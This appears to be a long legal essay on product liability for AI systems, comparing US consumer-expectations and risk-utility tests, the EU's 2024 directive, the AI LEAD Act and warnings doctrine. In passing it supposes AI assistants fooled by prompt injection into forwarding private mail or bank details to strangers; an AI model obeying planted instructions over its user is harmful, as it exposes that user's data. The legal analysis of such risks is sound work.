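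Ordinary users' expectations seem to be enough to judge some AI failures. If a lane-keeping system steers into a concrete barrier on a clear, dry highway, jurors don't need an engineer to explain what is wrong. People may have some equally firm expectations of AI assistants, even though the product is new, because they borrow them from human assistants. A secretary who forwarded the boss's private mail to a stranger because the stranger's letter said to would be fired. Few users could explain prompt injection, but they don't need to understand it to expect that an AI assistant won't do the same.

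Content filters are different because most people have used spam filters for years and know that some junk gets through and a real message occasionally disappears. They expect a filter to mostly work, but that expectation is too vague to help a jury decide whether missing 2% of abusive posts is a defect. The missed truck in the glare resembles both cases, because people know that the sun dazzles eyes and cameras but have no sense of how often it should make this camera fail.

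Ordinary people seem to have settled views about outrageous failures but hardly any about rates. Many disclosed gaps are rates, such as how many posts in a thousand a filter misses or how often an attack on a model succeeds. In California, a claim that an error rate was too high would very likely fall outside the consumer expectations test. Frequent updates make expectations even harder to form, because what users learned about a product in the spring may be wrong by autumn. The court in *Barker*, drawing on the law professor John Wade, acknowledged that consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, and it was writing about loaders and cars, which change much more slowly than AI models.

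### The case for keeping the test

Clune argues that every state should keep the consumer-expectations test available alongside the risk-utility test. Courts created strict product liability because injured people could rarely prove negligence when the manufacturer held the evidence. The consumer-expectations test relies on evidence that an injured person can provide. Requiring proof of a better design restores the old burden and lets a judge dismiss the case before a jury hears it. Rhode Island's courts have acknowledged that the consumer-expectations test is harsh on manufacturers, but they defended this because manufacturers know more about their products.

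The practical benefit may be smaller than this suggests. Clune cites a survey of the states that use only the classic test, which found that plaintiffs almost always brought evidence of an alternative design even though they didn't have to. Perhaps juries find a safer design persuasive whatever question the judge tells them to decide. Still, where such evidence is required and not just helpful, a plaintiff who can't produce it loses. That difference could be large with AI, because a plaintiff might need access to training data to propose a better model.

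Critics mostly object that the test is vague and its results unpredictable. States have responded by adding evidence about risks and benefits in difficult cases, which some critics call risk-utility under another name. The Oregon Court of Appeals disagreed in *Purdy v. Deere* (2021). It reversed a judgment because the jury had been told it could consider whether a mower's risk outweighed its usefulness, when such evidence should only have helped it decide what consumers expect. Judges evidently take the distinction seriously, but it is much less clear whether it would change jurors' decisions in many cases.

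The "perfection tax" argument leads to another defence of the test. Suppose two cars, identical except for automatic braking, each meet the same 100 dangerous situations. The car with braking avoids 90 of the crashes. The car without it crashes all 100 times. If a malfunction is any departure from what the developer intended, the first car has malfunctioned 10 times and its maker pays for each, while the second has not malfunctioned at all. (Its maker might still face a design claim for leaving braking out.)

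One proposed solution is to return to section 402A. On this reading, the section was really based on a promise, imposed by tort law, that a product will not malfunction in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. A defect is then a failure of performance, and nobody has to look for a flaw in the design. Consumers who have been adequately warned about a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to eliminate all risk, so the 10 crashes would not automatically be malfunctions. They would be if the braking performed more dangerously than the warning had led people to expect, for example by failing to respond to a stopped truck at noon.

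This does remove the penalty for adding a safety feature, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". The promise comes from tort law, so a contract term selling the software "as is" cannot cancel it, but the company can defeat a claim by warning about the same weakness. Treating warnings differently from contract terms makes sense when a warning is specific enough for a driver to act on, such as one about low sun. A notice that the system may fail at any time in any conditions is effectively a disclaimer, because the driver cannot act on it.

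Even honest, specific warnings can lower the standard over time. If every carmaker warns that its cameras fail in low sun, ordinary consumers will eventually expect them to fail, and a test based on consumers' actual expectations won't treat the weakness as a defect, even though every carmaker could have fixed it. This seems to me the most serious objection to such a test. European law instead uses what people are *entitled* to expect, which at least lets a court consider more than their actual expectations.

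### What Europeans may expect

The European Union replaced its 1985 rules with Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024). It covers software however the customer gets it, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter whether the driver was unusually trusting or had studied the manual. The public at large includes cyclists, so this test also resolves much of the cyclist problem.

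Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must take into account. The first is the product's presentation and characteristics, including its design, labelling and instructions. The manual is therefore relevant, but under a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles), warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Instructions can still help to establish what a product is for. A carmaker may fairly tell buyers that a parking aid is only for parking, but warning them that a highway driving system sometimes misses trucks there does much less to protect it from liability.

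Reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The lawmakers give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A driver whose attention drifts after the car has steered flawlessly for half an hour is a similar case. Another provision lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, so a court could find the car defective and still cut the award.

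The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it cannot argue in its defence that nobody programmed the product to behave that way. This rule applies most clearly to systems that keep learning in use. Most models stay fixed between releases, so the rules on updates matter more for them.

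When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court considers any failure to fulfil that purpose. The European Parliament and Council give a smoke alarm as the example. A filter sold to protect children looks similar, and emergency braking might qualify if a court treated its software as a product in its own right. This is a milder form of the perfection tax, because the failure to prevent harm counts against a safety product but not against a product that was never meant to prevent it. That failure is only one of several circumstances the court considers, so a smoke alarm that misses one unusual fire is not automatically defective.

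Other circumstances include the needs of the intended users, the effects of other products used alongside this one, mandatory safety rules, and recalls. A recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. The existence of a better product or an update also does not prove that the older one was defective, so a company can fix the glare problem without admitting that the earlier version was defective.

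Some AI failures fall outside the directive because of the kind of harm they cause. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If an AI assistant deletes someone's only copy of their family photos, they may have a claim. A breach of privacy alone does not count as damage under the directive, so someone whose assistant forwards a private email to a stranger has to rely on other law, such as data protection.

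### Proving a defect, and fixing one after sale

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if their case is plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include test logs describing a gap that the company never disclosed. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, such as an exploding bottle. Carmakers will very likely argue that a car's failure to detect a truck is not an obvious malfunction if the manual listed that limitation.

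A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. Lawmakers had AI in mind, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or how its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, as one of its recitals expressly states, but it does take away a defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect lies in software within its control, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it is able to send updates, which for a connected car could be most of the car's life. Suppose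 a carmaker learns in 2029 that low sun on a wet road blinds a camera it sold in 2027. It may decide not to send a fix, but it cannot then rely on having sold a car that met the expectations of 2027. If it sends a fix and the owner carelessly fails to install it, a court may reduce the owner's compensation.

In Europe, the state-of-knowledge defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't defend itself by saying it never looked. A company that disclosed a gap can almost never use this defence for it, because its own manual is evidence that somebody had discovered the gap. A manufacturer may therefore lose a defence by disclosing a gap, and disclosure doesn't make a defective product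 safe. That could tempt companies to write less down, although this is risky because courts can order them to produce evidence.

A company also can't use contract terms to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person under the directive, so an "as is" clause has no effect on these claims.

### Where the directive has become law

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, the date in the original text before it was corrected. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A big enough update could bring an older car under the new directive.

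Each member state has to write the directive into its national law by 9 December 2026. Around August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and on 1 December Nicolas confirmed that the law had passed and would apply from 9 December (*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

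National laws will differ somewhat, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. States may drop the state-of-knowledge defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith report that Finland will still exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the easier standard of proof, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

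Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law implements it. Until then, an Austrian hurt by a defective app would have to rely on the country's existing product liability law, which its courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

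## When does a safer alternative turn a gap into a defect?

Most American courts judge a design mainly by comparing it with an alternative the maker could have chosen. If drivers can switch on a steering assistant on roads where it doesn't work properly, jurors would ask whether the maker could have kept it off on those roads, and at what cost.

### The price of a precaution

The comparison comes from an older rule about carelessness. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. A federal appeals court had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) Judge Learned Hand expressed the answer as algebra. Someone who omits a precaution is careless if

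B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose an attendant costs $50 for the day, and without one there is a 1% chance of losing a $10,000 barge. The expected loss is $100, so the owner should have paid for the attendant. Few precautions work every time, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

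Section 2(b) of the third Restatement, which contains the reasonable-alternative-design test, requires much the same comparison. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the section, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they meant to capture Hand's formula in plain words. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to calling design cases strict liability, and the drafters did not want to be remembered for trying to abolish it.

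Some courts give jurors a longer list, which the law professor John Wade published in 1973. The model instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999) include his seven factors:

1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public
2. how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
3. whether a safer substitute could have met the same need
4. whether the maker could have removed the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
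5. whether users could have avoided the danger by taking care
6. whether users would have known about the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings
7. whether the maker could have spread the loss through its prices or insurance

New Jersey judges don't put the seventh factor to the jury, and they use the others only where the facts make them relevant, because most cases depend on the alternative design. A disclosed limitation is considered under the sixth factor, which concerns what foreseeable users would know. They may know much less than the manual contains.

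Lawyers disagree about how many states require plaintiffs to show a safer alternative design. Twerski and Henderson maintain that in the overwhelming majority, a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of one. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted this demanding test, although most weigh risk against utility in some form. They may be counting different things, since a trial judge can dismiss a claim for lack of an alternative even where the state's highest court has never formally required one. The law firm Bradley (2014) also quotes critics of the requirement. One professor thought it contradicted the basic policies of product liability law, and another critic accused its drafters of adopting the views of special interests.

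California puts more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under the second test in the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the injured person has to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that evidence about the cost and feasibility of other designs is technical and that the manufacturer usually has it.

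Ray Barker jumped from a tipping loader, and falling lumber hit him. His experts said the machine should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and a seat belt. The manufacturer's experts replied that the loader was too bulky to roll over completely and that a belt would have stopped the operator from getting out quickly. If jurors can't decide which experts to believe, the party with the burden of proof loses. In most states the injured person has that burden, but under *Barker*'s second test the manufacturer does.

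According to Midpage's summary of *Demara v. The Raymond Corp*, a 2017 suit against a forklift maker, a California appeals court reversed a ruling for the maker because the company had not met this burden. Its expert had covered the design's benefits but not its risks, the alternatives or their cost. An AI developer would face the same burden, and would usually be the only party with the training data and test results needed to meet it.

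### One change, not the whole product

Jurors could in principle weigh the whole product or only the feature in dispute. Suppose a steering assistant is worth $300 million a year to its owners and causes $20 million of harm. If jurors weigh the whole product, it passes easily, and it would still pass if it caused ten times as much harm. A maker could then leave out almost any precaution, however cheap, as long as the product remained worth having.

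The Hand formula avoids this by weighing a single precaution against the harm that it alone would prevent. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a national survey of appellate decisions, found that courts usually speak of the product's risks and utility. But they intend jurors to decide the narrower "microbalance" of one design feature's costs and benefits, and jurors ordinarily do.

Makers also benefit from the narrow comparison. If jurors could weigh a kind of product's total harm against its total usefulness, they could condemn all motorcycles, or every driver-assistance system that relies on an inattentive human. Twerski and Henderson call this category liability and report that American courts have never imposed it. New Jersey's highest court came close in a 1983 case about an above-ground swimming pool, but the legislature largely barred such claims four years later.

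A maker also does not have to choose the best design. Several versions of a product can be reasonably safe, so a plaintiff who proves that another version was slightly better has not necessarily proved a defect.

### What could the maker have changed?

The alternatives in *Barker* were physical parts made of steel and webbing. The maker of a learned system has more options, many of them outside the trained model.

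The cheapest safer alternative is often a different operating threshold. If a car brakes when its software is 90% sure of an obstacle, the maker could lower the threshold to 70%, but the car would then brake more often for shadows. Similarly, lowering a content filter's threshold wrongly blocks more posts. The maker could also add something that fails in different circumstances, such as a radar that still works in sun glare or a second model that checks the first one's output. These additions raise the price of every unit or slow the system down.

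Usage controls restrict when people can use the model without changing the model itself. The burden falls mostly on careful users, who lose a feature that was working for them. An AI assistant can also ask a person to confirm before it sends an email or deletes a file. This works best when the assistant rarely asks, because someone who has already approved 40 harmless requests that day probably won't read the next one closely. For assistants that read text from strangers, developers can also separate the software that reads the text from the software that takes actions.

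The last option is to withhold the feature. Whether this counts as an alternative design depends on what the product is. A car without automated steering is still a car, so a plaintiff can present it as a safer version of the same product. But if the maker sells the steering software separately, withholding it leaves no product, and the claim starts to look like category liability. An email assistant that drafts replies but can't send them is still an assistant, though a seller who advertised its assistant as a way to stop dealing with email would say that the plaintiff is describing a different product.

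### A fix that causes other crashes

Changing the model is the obvious alternative, but it is the hardest to prove safer. Suppose a fleet's cameras miss 300 of the 10,000 trucks they meet in low sun each year. After a crash, the injured driver's expert retrains the model with thousands of extra sunset pictures. The new version recognises the truck in the crash recording and would miss only 100 trucks a year. But it would also miss 500 of the million pedestrians the fleet meets at dusk each year, up from 200.

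The retrained model would have prevented this crash, but it misses 300 more pedestrians while missing 200 fewer trucks. Unless a missed truck is at least 1.5 times as dangerous as a missed pedestrian, the retrained model makes the fleet less safe. Under New Jersey's instructions, an alternative design that would have prevented the plaintiff's accident is still not reasonable unless it makes the product safer overall.

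The problem of a fix causing new failures is older than machine learning. The court in *Barker* discussed an earlier case in which a car exploded in a collision because its fuel tank was in a vulnerable spot near the rear bumper. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but caused others in more common kinds of crash. Engineers can usually work out which crashes a new tank position would affect. Retraining, by contrast, may change every parameter in a network, and nobody can tell from the sunset pictures that they should look for new mistakes at dusk.

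The only way to find out whether a retrained model is worse elsewhere is to run a broad set of tests on both versions, which the developer can do easily and the plaintiff often can't do at all. The burden of proof may therefore decide the case. In a state that requires the plaintiff to prove a better design, a developer can answer every retraining proposal by saying that the new model might be worse at something else. Under *Barker*'s second test, the developer would have to run the comparison and show the jury the results.

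A safer alternative is much easier to prove when it leaves the model unchanged. A lockout on unsuitable roads can't make the car worse at recognising pedestrians on the highway, so the parties only have to argue about what drivers gain and lose on the roads where the system is off. This may be one reason plaintiffs have started to target guardrails and default settings. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes something similar as a rule of evidence, under which courts would examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, without having to explain why the model did what it did.

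A plaintiff may want to use the developer's next release as evidence, since it shows that the developer built a better version. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later fix to prove a defect, although a judge may admit evidence of the fix if the company disputes that it was feasible. California courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. This difference could matter a great deal to a company that updates its model every few weeks.

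### A lockout that costs $10 million

Take an invented fleet whose steering assistant works on any road with painted lines. A lockout on unsuitable roads would cost $10 million in money and lost convenience. Without it, the maker expects four crashes there, at $5 million each. The lockout would prevent 70% of them, which saves

4 × $5 million × 70% = $14 million

This is more than the $10 million cost, so leaving the lockout out is a defect.

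Now suppose the maker also gives a warning, and the warning alone prevents 60% of the crashes. The remaining loss is $8 million, of which the lockout would save

$8 million × 70% = $5.6 million

The car and the road are the same as before, but more drivers now switch the system off in time, so the lockout is no longer worth its cost and the gap remains a limitation.

| Crashes the warning prevents | Remaining loss | Saved by the lockout | Without the lockout, the gap is |
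|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $14 million | a defect |
| 20% | $16 million | $11.2 million | a defect |
| 40% | $12 million | $8.4 million | a limitation |
| 60% | $8 million | $5.6 million | a limitation |

The result changes when the warning prevents about 29% of the crashes. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on how many users heed it. A sentence in the manual that prevents 3% of crashes makes practically no difference, because the lockout still saves almost $13.6 million.

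Even a widely heeded warning can prevent fewer crashes than the compliance rate suggests, because the drivers who follow it are probably the careful ones. Suppose 60% of drivers obey, but they would have had only a quarter of the crashes without the warning. The remaining loss is then $15 million, the lockout saves $10.5 million, and the gap is a defect again. A survey showing that most customers understood the warning would not reveal this.

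The plaintiff also gets to choose which alternative to propose, so a maker that rejects one fix as too expensive still has to consider cheaper ones. For example, a narrower lockout, only for roads with cross traffic, might cost $2 million and save $4 million by preventing half of the crashes that remain after the good warning. The maker should then have fitted it, even though the full lockout was too expensive.

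This result depends on the dollar values assigned to crashes and lost convenience. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses. If each crash in the example killed one person and jurors used that figure, the full lockout would save about $14.6 million even with the good warning in place, and it would be worth its cost. The estimate of lost convenience is even less reliable, since the maker has an interest in setting it high.

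Companies have reason to be nervous about writing such calculations down. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Ford could have corrected the design cheaply, and the court was appalled that it had balanced lives against profits. A jury applying section 2(b) makes much the same comparison. The difference may be that Ford's fixes were cheap, which would make the Pinto an easy case under Hand's formula too. Even so, a company lawyer might understandably conclude that it is safer not to put the comparison in writing.

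### Does "no one can fix this yet" excuse a release?

New Jersey gives makers a complete defence if, when the product left their control, no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Most American courts likewise judge a design by what was knowable when the product was sold. Twerski and Henderson count only a small minority that use knowledge available at trial.

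A safer design can be feasible even if competitors don't use it. A cheap lockout, for example, is still feasible if every carmaker omits it. Competitors' designs do help to show what is practical. In *Barker*, the maker pointed out that no rival loader with a similar lifting height had stabilising arms, though one competitor offered them as an option on a taller machine.

The date of sale is hard to apply to software that changes after it is sold. A weakness that nobody could fix in March may have a standard remedy by October. Someone who subscribed in March and is harmed in November was using November's version, so the developer arguably distributed the product again with each update. A car that never receives an update is more like Barker's loader, and its maker can argue that the relevant date is the day it left the factory.

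An older rule, comment k of section 402A in the second Restatement, covers unavoidably unsafe products, which nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but which doctors were right to use because rabies is almost always fatal. Such a product isn't defective if the seller properly prepares it and warns about it. Comment k also covers some new drugs that are justified by the experience available, even though nobody can yet be sure they are safe.

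A developer could try to use this argument for prompt injection. It might say that no known training method stops a language model from ever following a planted instruction, and that it had warned everybody about this. Courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, so the developer would first need a court to extend it.

Even then, the excuse would often be too broad, because a developer may be able to make a product safer without fixing the model inside it. If nobody can stop an email assistant from being fooled, the developer can still require confirmation before it forwards anything to a new address. The rabies patient also had no better option, whereas a person without an email assistant can answer their own email. The rule would be much easier to justify for an AI system that detects cancers doctors miss than for one that organizes an inbox.

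Drugs also reach patients through a doctor, after a regulator has reviewed trials of their risks and benefits. Sharkey proposes a similar system for AI, with strict review before release and lawsuits afterwards. Without such a review, only the developer has judged that the benefits justify the risk.

Comment k requires more of a maker than section 2(b) does. Under comment k, the product's benefits have to justify selling it at all. Under section 2(b), if no safer alternative exists, the design claim normally fails even if the product wasn't worth selling. The main exception is for designs so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable maker would sell them, such as the Restatement's example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets at children.

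Under section 2(b), "no one can fix this yet" is close to a full defence to a design claim if it is true of the whole product. A developer who shows only that the model can't be fixed hasn't ruled out the lockout, the confirmation step or the missing feature as safer alternatives.

### Should the maker pay anyway?

Suppose the lockout is impossible and the fleet causes its $20 million of crashes whatever the maker does. Under a fault-based rule, the injured people bear that loss even if the maker earns $100 million from the feature. Courts adopted strict liability in manufacturing cases because negligence is hard to prove and because makers can test their products and spread losses through prices and insurance. Sharkey, who recounts these reasons, considers them weaker for design defects in general. They seem fairly strong for a learned system, where the maker collects data from the whole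 fleet and the injured person may have no realistic way to prove a better model was possible.

Strict liability would also affect how much of a risky product a company sells. If the maker must pay the $20 million, it will sell the feature only if customers value it enough to cover that cost. Under a fault-based rule, it can double the fleet, and therefore the crashes, without paying more in damages. Strict liability also gives the company a better incentive to look for a fix, because it saves money by preventing crashes. Under section 2(b), by contrast, discovering a fix may create a duty to install it.

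Twerski and Henderson object to making companies pay for all the harm their products cause. First, causation alone can't sort out claims, because almost everything contributes to almost every accident. Second, nobody could insure the losses, because users who can count on compensation would have too little reason to be careful.

The second reply is weaker for a steering assistant than for a power saw. Drivers have their own lives at stake, courts can reduce an award to a careless user, and a cyclist in the next lane doesn't choose how carefully the driver behaves. The first reply is a serious problem for language models. If an assistant recommends a restaurant and the user has an accident on the way there, the recommendation helped to cause the accident, but few people would want the developer to pay damages. We need some idea of a defect to separate this case from one in which the assistant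 sends the user's bank details to a stranger.

The drafters themselves offer a middle position. They accept strict liability for designs that malfunction by defeating their own obvious purpose, because such failures work like manufacturing defects. A plaintiff then doesn't need to propose an alternative. For AI, the parties would dispute what counts as a malfunction, particularly when the maker had documented the failure.

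### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill before the US Senate, would write much of section 2(b) into federal law for AI. A person who claims a developer's design was defective would have to prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it left the product not reasonably safe.

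The bill's definition of "design" is broader than anything in the Restatement. It includes the choice of training data and the system's training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. It also includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer couldn't easily argue that an unplanned behaviour was not part of the design. A plaintiff could propose a better dataset or longer testing as the safer alternative, although these fixes might still break something else.

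Claimants would not need to show a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this term. Courts might follow the Restatement and reserve it for equivalents of the toy gun, or they might read it more broadly. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. A product that broke an applicable safety law would automatically be defective with regard to the risks that law was meant to reduce.

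The bill's drafting may leave plaintiffs a larger opening. They must prove an alternative when they claim that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design. But a separate provision makes developers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used, or misused in a foreseeable way, even if they took all possible care. The bill doesn't define that condition, and the provision's wording comes almost directly from section 402A. A plaintiff with no alternative to offer would very likely sue under this provision, and courts would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that.

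In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes AI-specific statutes in general, arguing that they date quickly and favour established companies, whereas judges can adapt general rules case by case. This criticism only partly applies to the bill, because most of its test for design is the general rule. The bill would add a federal claim that people in every state could bring and, for that claim, a clear answer to whether AI is a product.

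Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors on 18 March 2026. PRIA's tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists the bill as introduced, with no recorded votes. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which is also when Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

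Newer proposals target particular kinds of victim or harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

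## Does telling users about a gap stop it being a defect?

Jurors can consider a warning when they weigh a design's risks or ask what a consumer would expect. For decades, some American courts went further and treated a good warning as a complete defense to a design claim. Under that approach, a carmaker whose camera misses trucks in low sun could defeat the claim by warning drivers of the problem clearly enough.

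### Two comments on warnings

The approach comes from comment j, another of the explanatory notes to section 402A of the second Restatement. It lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. A product that carries a warning and "is safe for use if [the warning] is followed" is therefore not defective. A car with the dazzled camera would be safe if every driver took over at sunset as the manual instructs, so under comment j the gap is a limitation rather than a defect.

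Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a warning doesn't excuse a maker from changing a design if the maker could reasonably design out the risk and the warning would leave a significant part of it in place. According to the comment, a warning may not reach the people who use the product, and those it does reach may be inattentive or see little reason to comply. Where no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough. Machinery engineers follow much the same order, with design changes first and warnings for the risks that remain.

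The drafters illustrate the rule with a worker who jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, loses his balance and has his foot severed by the compactor. The truck carries a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. Because he falls rather than choosing to ignore the warning, only a guard could have protected him.

Judges in each state can still choose between the two comments. Two appeals courts considered the question within a year of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

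### A tyre on the wrong wheel

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch truck tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, which was too large for it. As he inflated the tyre, its bead, the hoop of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, broke and the tyre exploded. The label, quoted in the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), had a picture of a worker thrown into the air and carried a warning never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez had seen the label and was leaning over the tyre, but he assumed the wheel was 16 inches because another 16-inch tyre had just come off it.

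Martinez's lawyers argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, and they didn't criticise the label. Goodrich made its bead from several parallel wires joined at a splice, where it tended to break. Some competitors used a computer-controlled machine to wind a single thicker wire without the weak joint. According to one of Goodrich's own experts, the spliced bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch on a mismatched wheel, while the single wire would hold until at least 130. Goodyear had used the single-wire bead in some truck tyres since 1977. Goodrich adopted it for a different line of truck tyres in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

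At the 1996 oral argument in *Uniroyal v. Martinez*, Goodrich's lawyer told the Texas Supreme Court that the accident was "an obvious misuse of the tire". The company relied on comment j, since the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. The court rejected comment j and, by five votes to four, upheld the award of compensation. It reasoned that people often fail to follow basic warnings, so a maker should not be able to substitute a warning for a reasonable safer design. A Goodrich engineer had agreed at trial that people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design. The label remained a factor for the jury to weigh.

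Justice Nathan Hecht, dissenting, also thought comment j was wrong, but he would have ruled for Goodrich under comment l. The stronger bead would only have raised the pressure at which a mismatched tyre explodes, whereas Martinez could have avoided the injury completely by not leaning over the tyre. Hecht also pointed out that only one other claim had ever involved a tyre with this kind of label, although thousands were in use. This is the best evidence in the case that the warning worked, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knew how many people had tried to put a labelled tyre on the wrong wheel.

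### A saw without its guards

Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi mitre saw in February 1995. The next day he found that its blade guards stopped the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood about four inches high. He undid four screws, took the guards off and finished the cut. He kept working without them for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off the saw, cut through part of his thumb and gashed his leg.

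The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using the saw without the guards, and Hood had read most of them. He complained that none of them mentioned that the blade could come off. He had thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade.

In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Wilkinson (1999) ruled for Ryobi on behalf of a federal appeals court applying Maryland law. He thought Hood underestimated the drawbacks of a more detailed label, because although another line costs almost nothing to print, labels that try to cover every possible accident become unreadable. On the design claim, he quoted comment j and held that Ryobi did not have to predict that a customer would violate clear warnings, even though another customer had sued it over a similar accident years earlier.

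Wilkinson also answered comment l. He wrote that everyone has lapses of attention and that a warning against carelessness shouldn't excuse a maker from fitting reasonable safeguards. Maryland's courts had already held that telling users to keep their fingers away from the blade did not excuse selling a saw without guards. But Hood had deliberately removed a safeguard that Ryobi had supplied.

That fact largely reconciles the two decisions, because Ryobi had fitted a safer design that its customer removed, while Goodrich had never fitted one. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Texas court expected makers to plan for people who ignore warnings, and the federal court did not, at least when the warnings were as clear as Ryobi's.

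A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor is fairly clearly in Hood's position. A driver who glances at a phone after an uneventful half hour is closer to the garbage worker. An AI assistant with a setting that turns off all confirmation requests falls somewhere between. The user who changes the setting removes a guard, as Hood did, but uses a switch that the developer provided, while Hood had to use a screwdriver. Hood removed his guards because they got in the way of an ordinary job. An assistant that interrupts its user every few minutes also gets in the way, so the developer can probably foresee that many users will turn the interruptions off.

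### Why people don't follow warnings

The drafters of comment l cited *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*, a 1994 article by the law professor Howard Latin. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) sets out his argument in detail. Latin thought that comment j assumed a "Rational Risk Calculator", who reads the warning, works out the odds and picks a preferred level of risk. He proposed assuming someone prone to mistakes and momentary inattention instead.

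Some people never take in the warning, perhaps because they read poorly, face too many labels at once, or leave the matter to someone else, such as a doctor. Those who do read it have other reasons to discount it. Most uses of most products end safely, so people generalise from their own good experience. A buyer who finds the warning inside the box has already paid and is reluctant to believe the purchase was a mistake. People tend to blame accidents on other people's poor judgment and consider themselves unusually careful. They also undervalue precautions that reduce a danger without removing it, such as most of the advice in a manual. Latin concluded that consumers underestimate most product risks most of the time.

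The economist Kip Viscusi accepted many of these failings but rejected the conclusion. He argued that if a warning doesn't get through, that warning is at fault and someone should write a better one. People also overestimate some risks, especially small or heavily publicised ones. He pointed to falls in American cigarette smoking and saccharin sales after warnings appeared, and to an experiment in which labels informed up to 33% of consumers about the dangers of household bleach.

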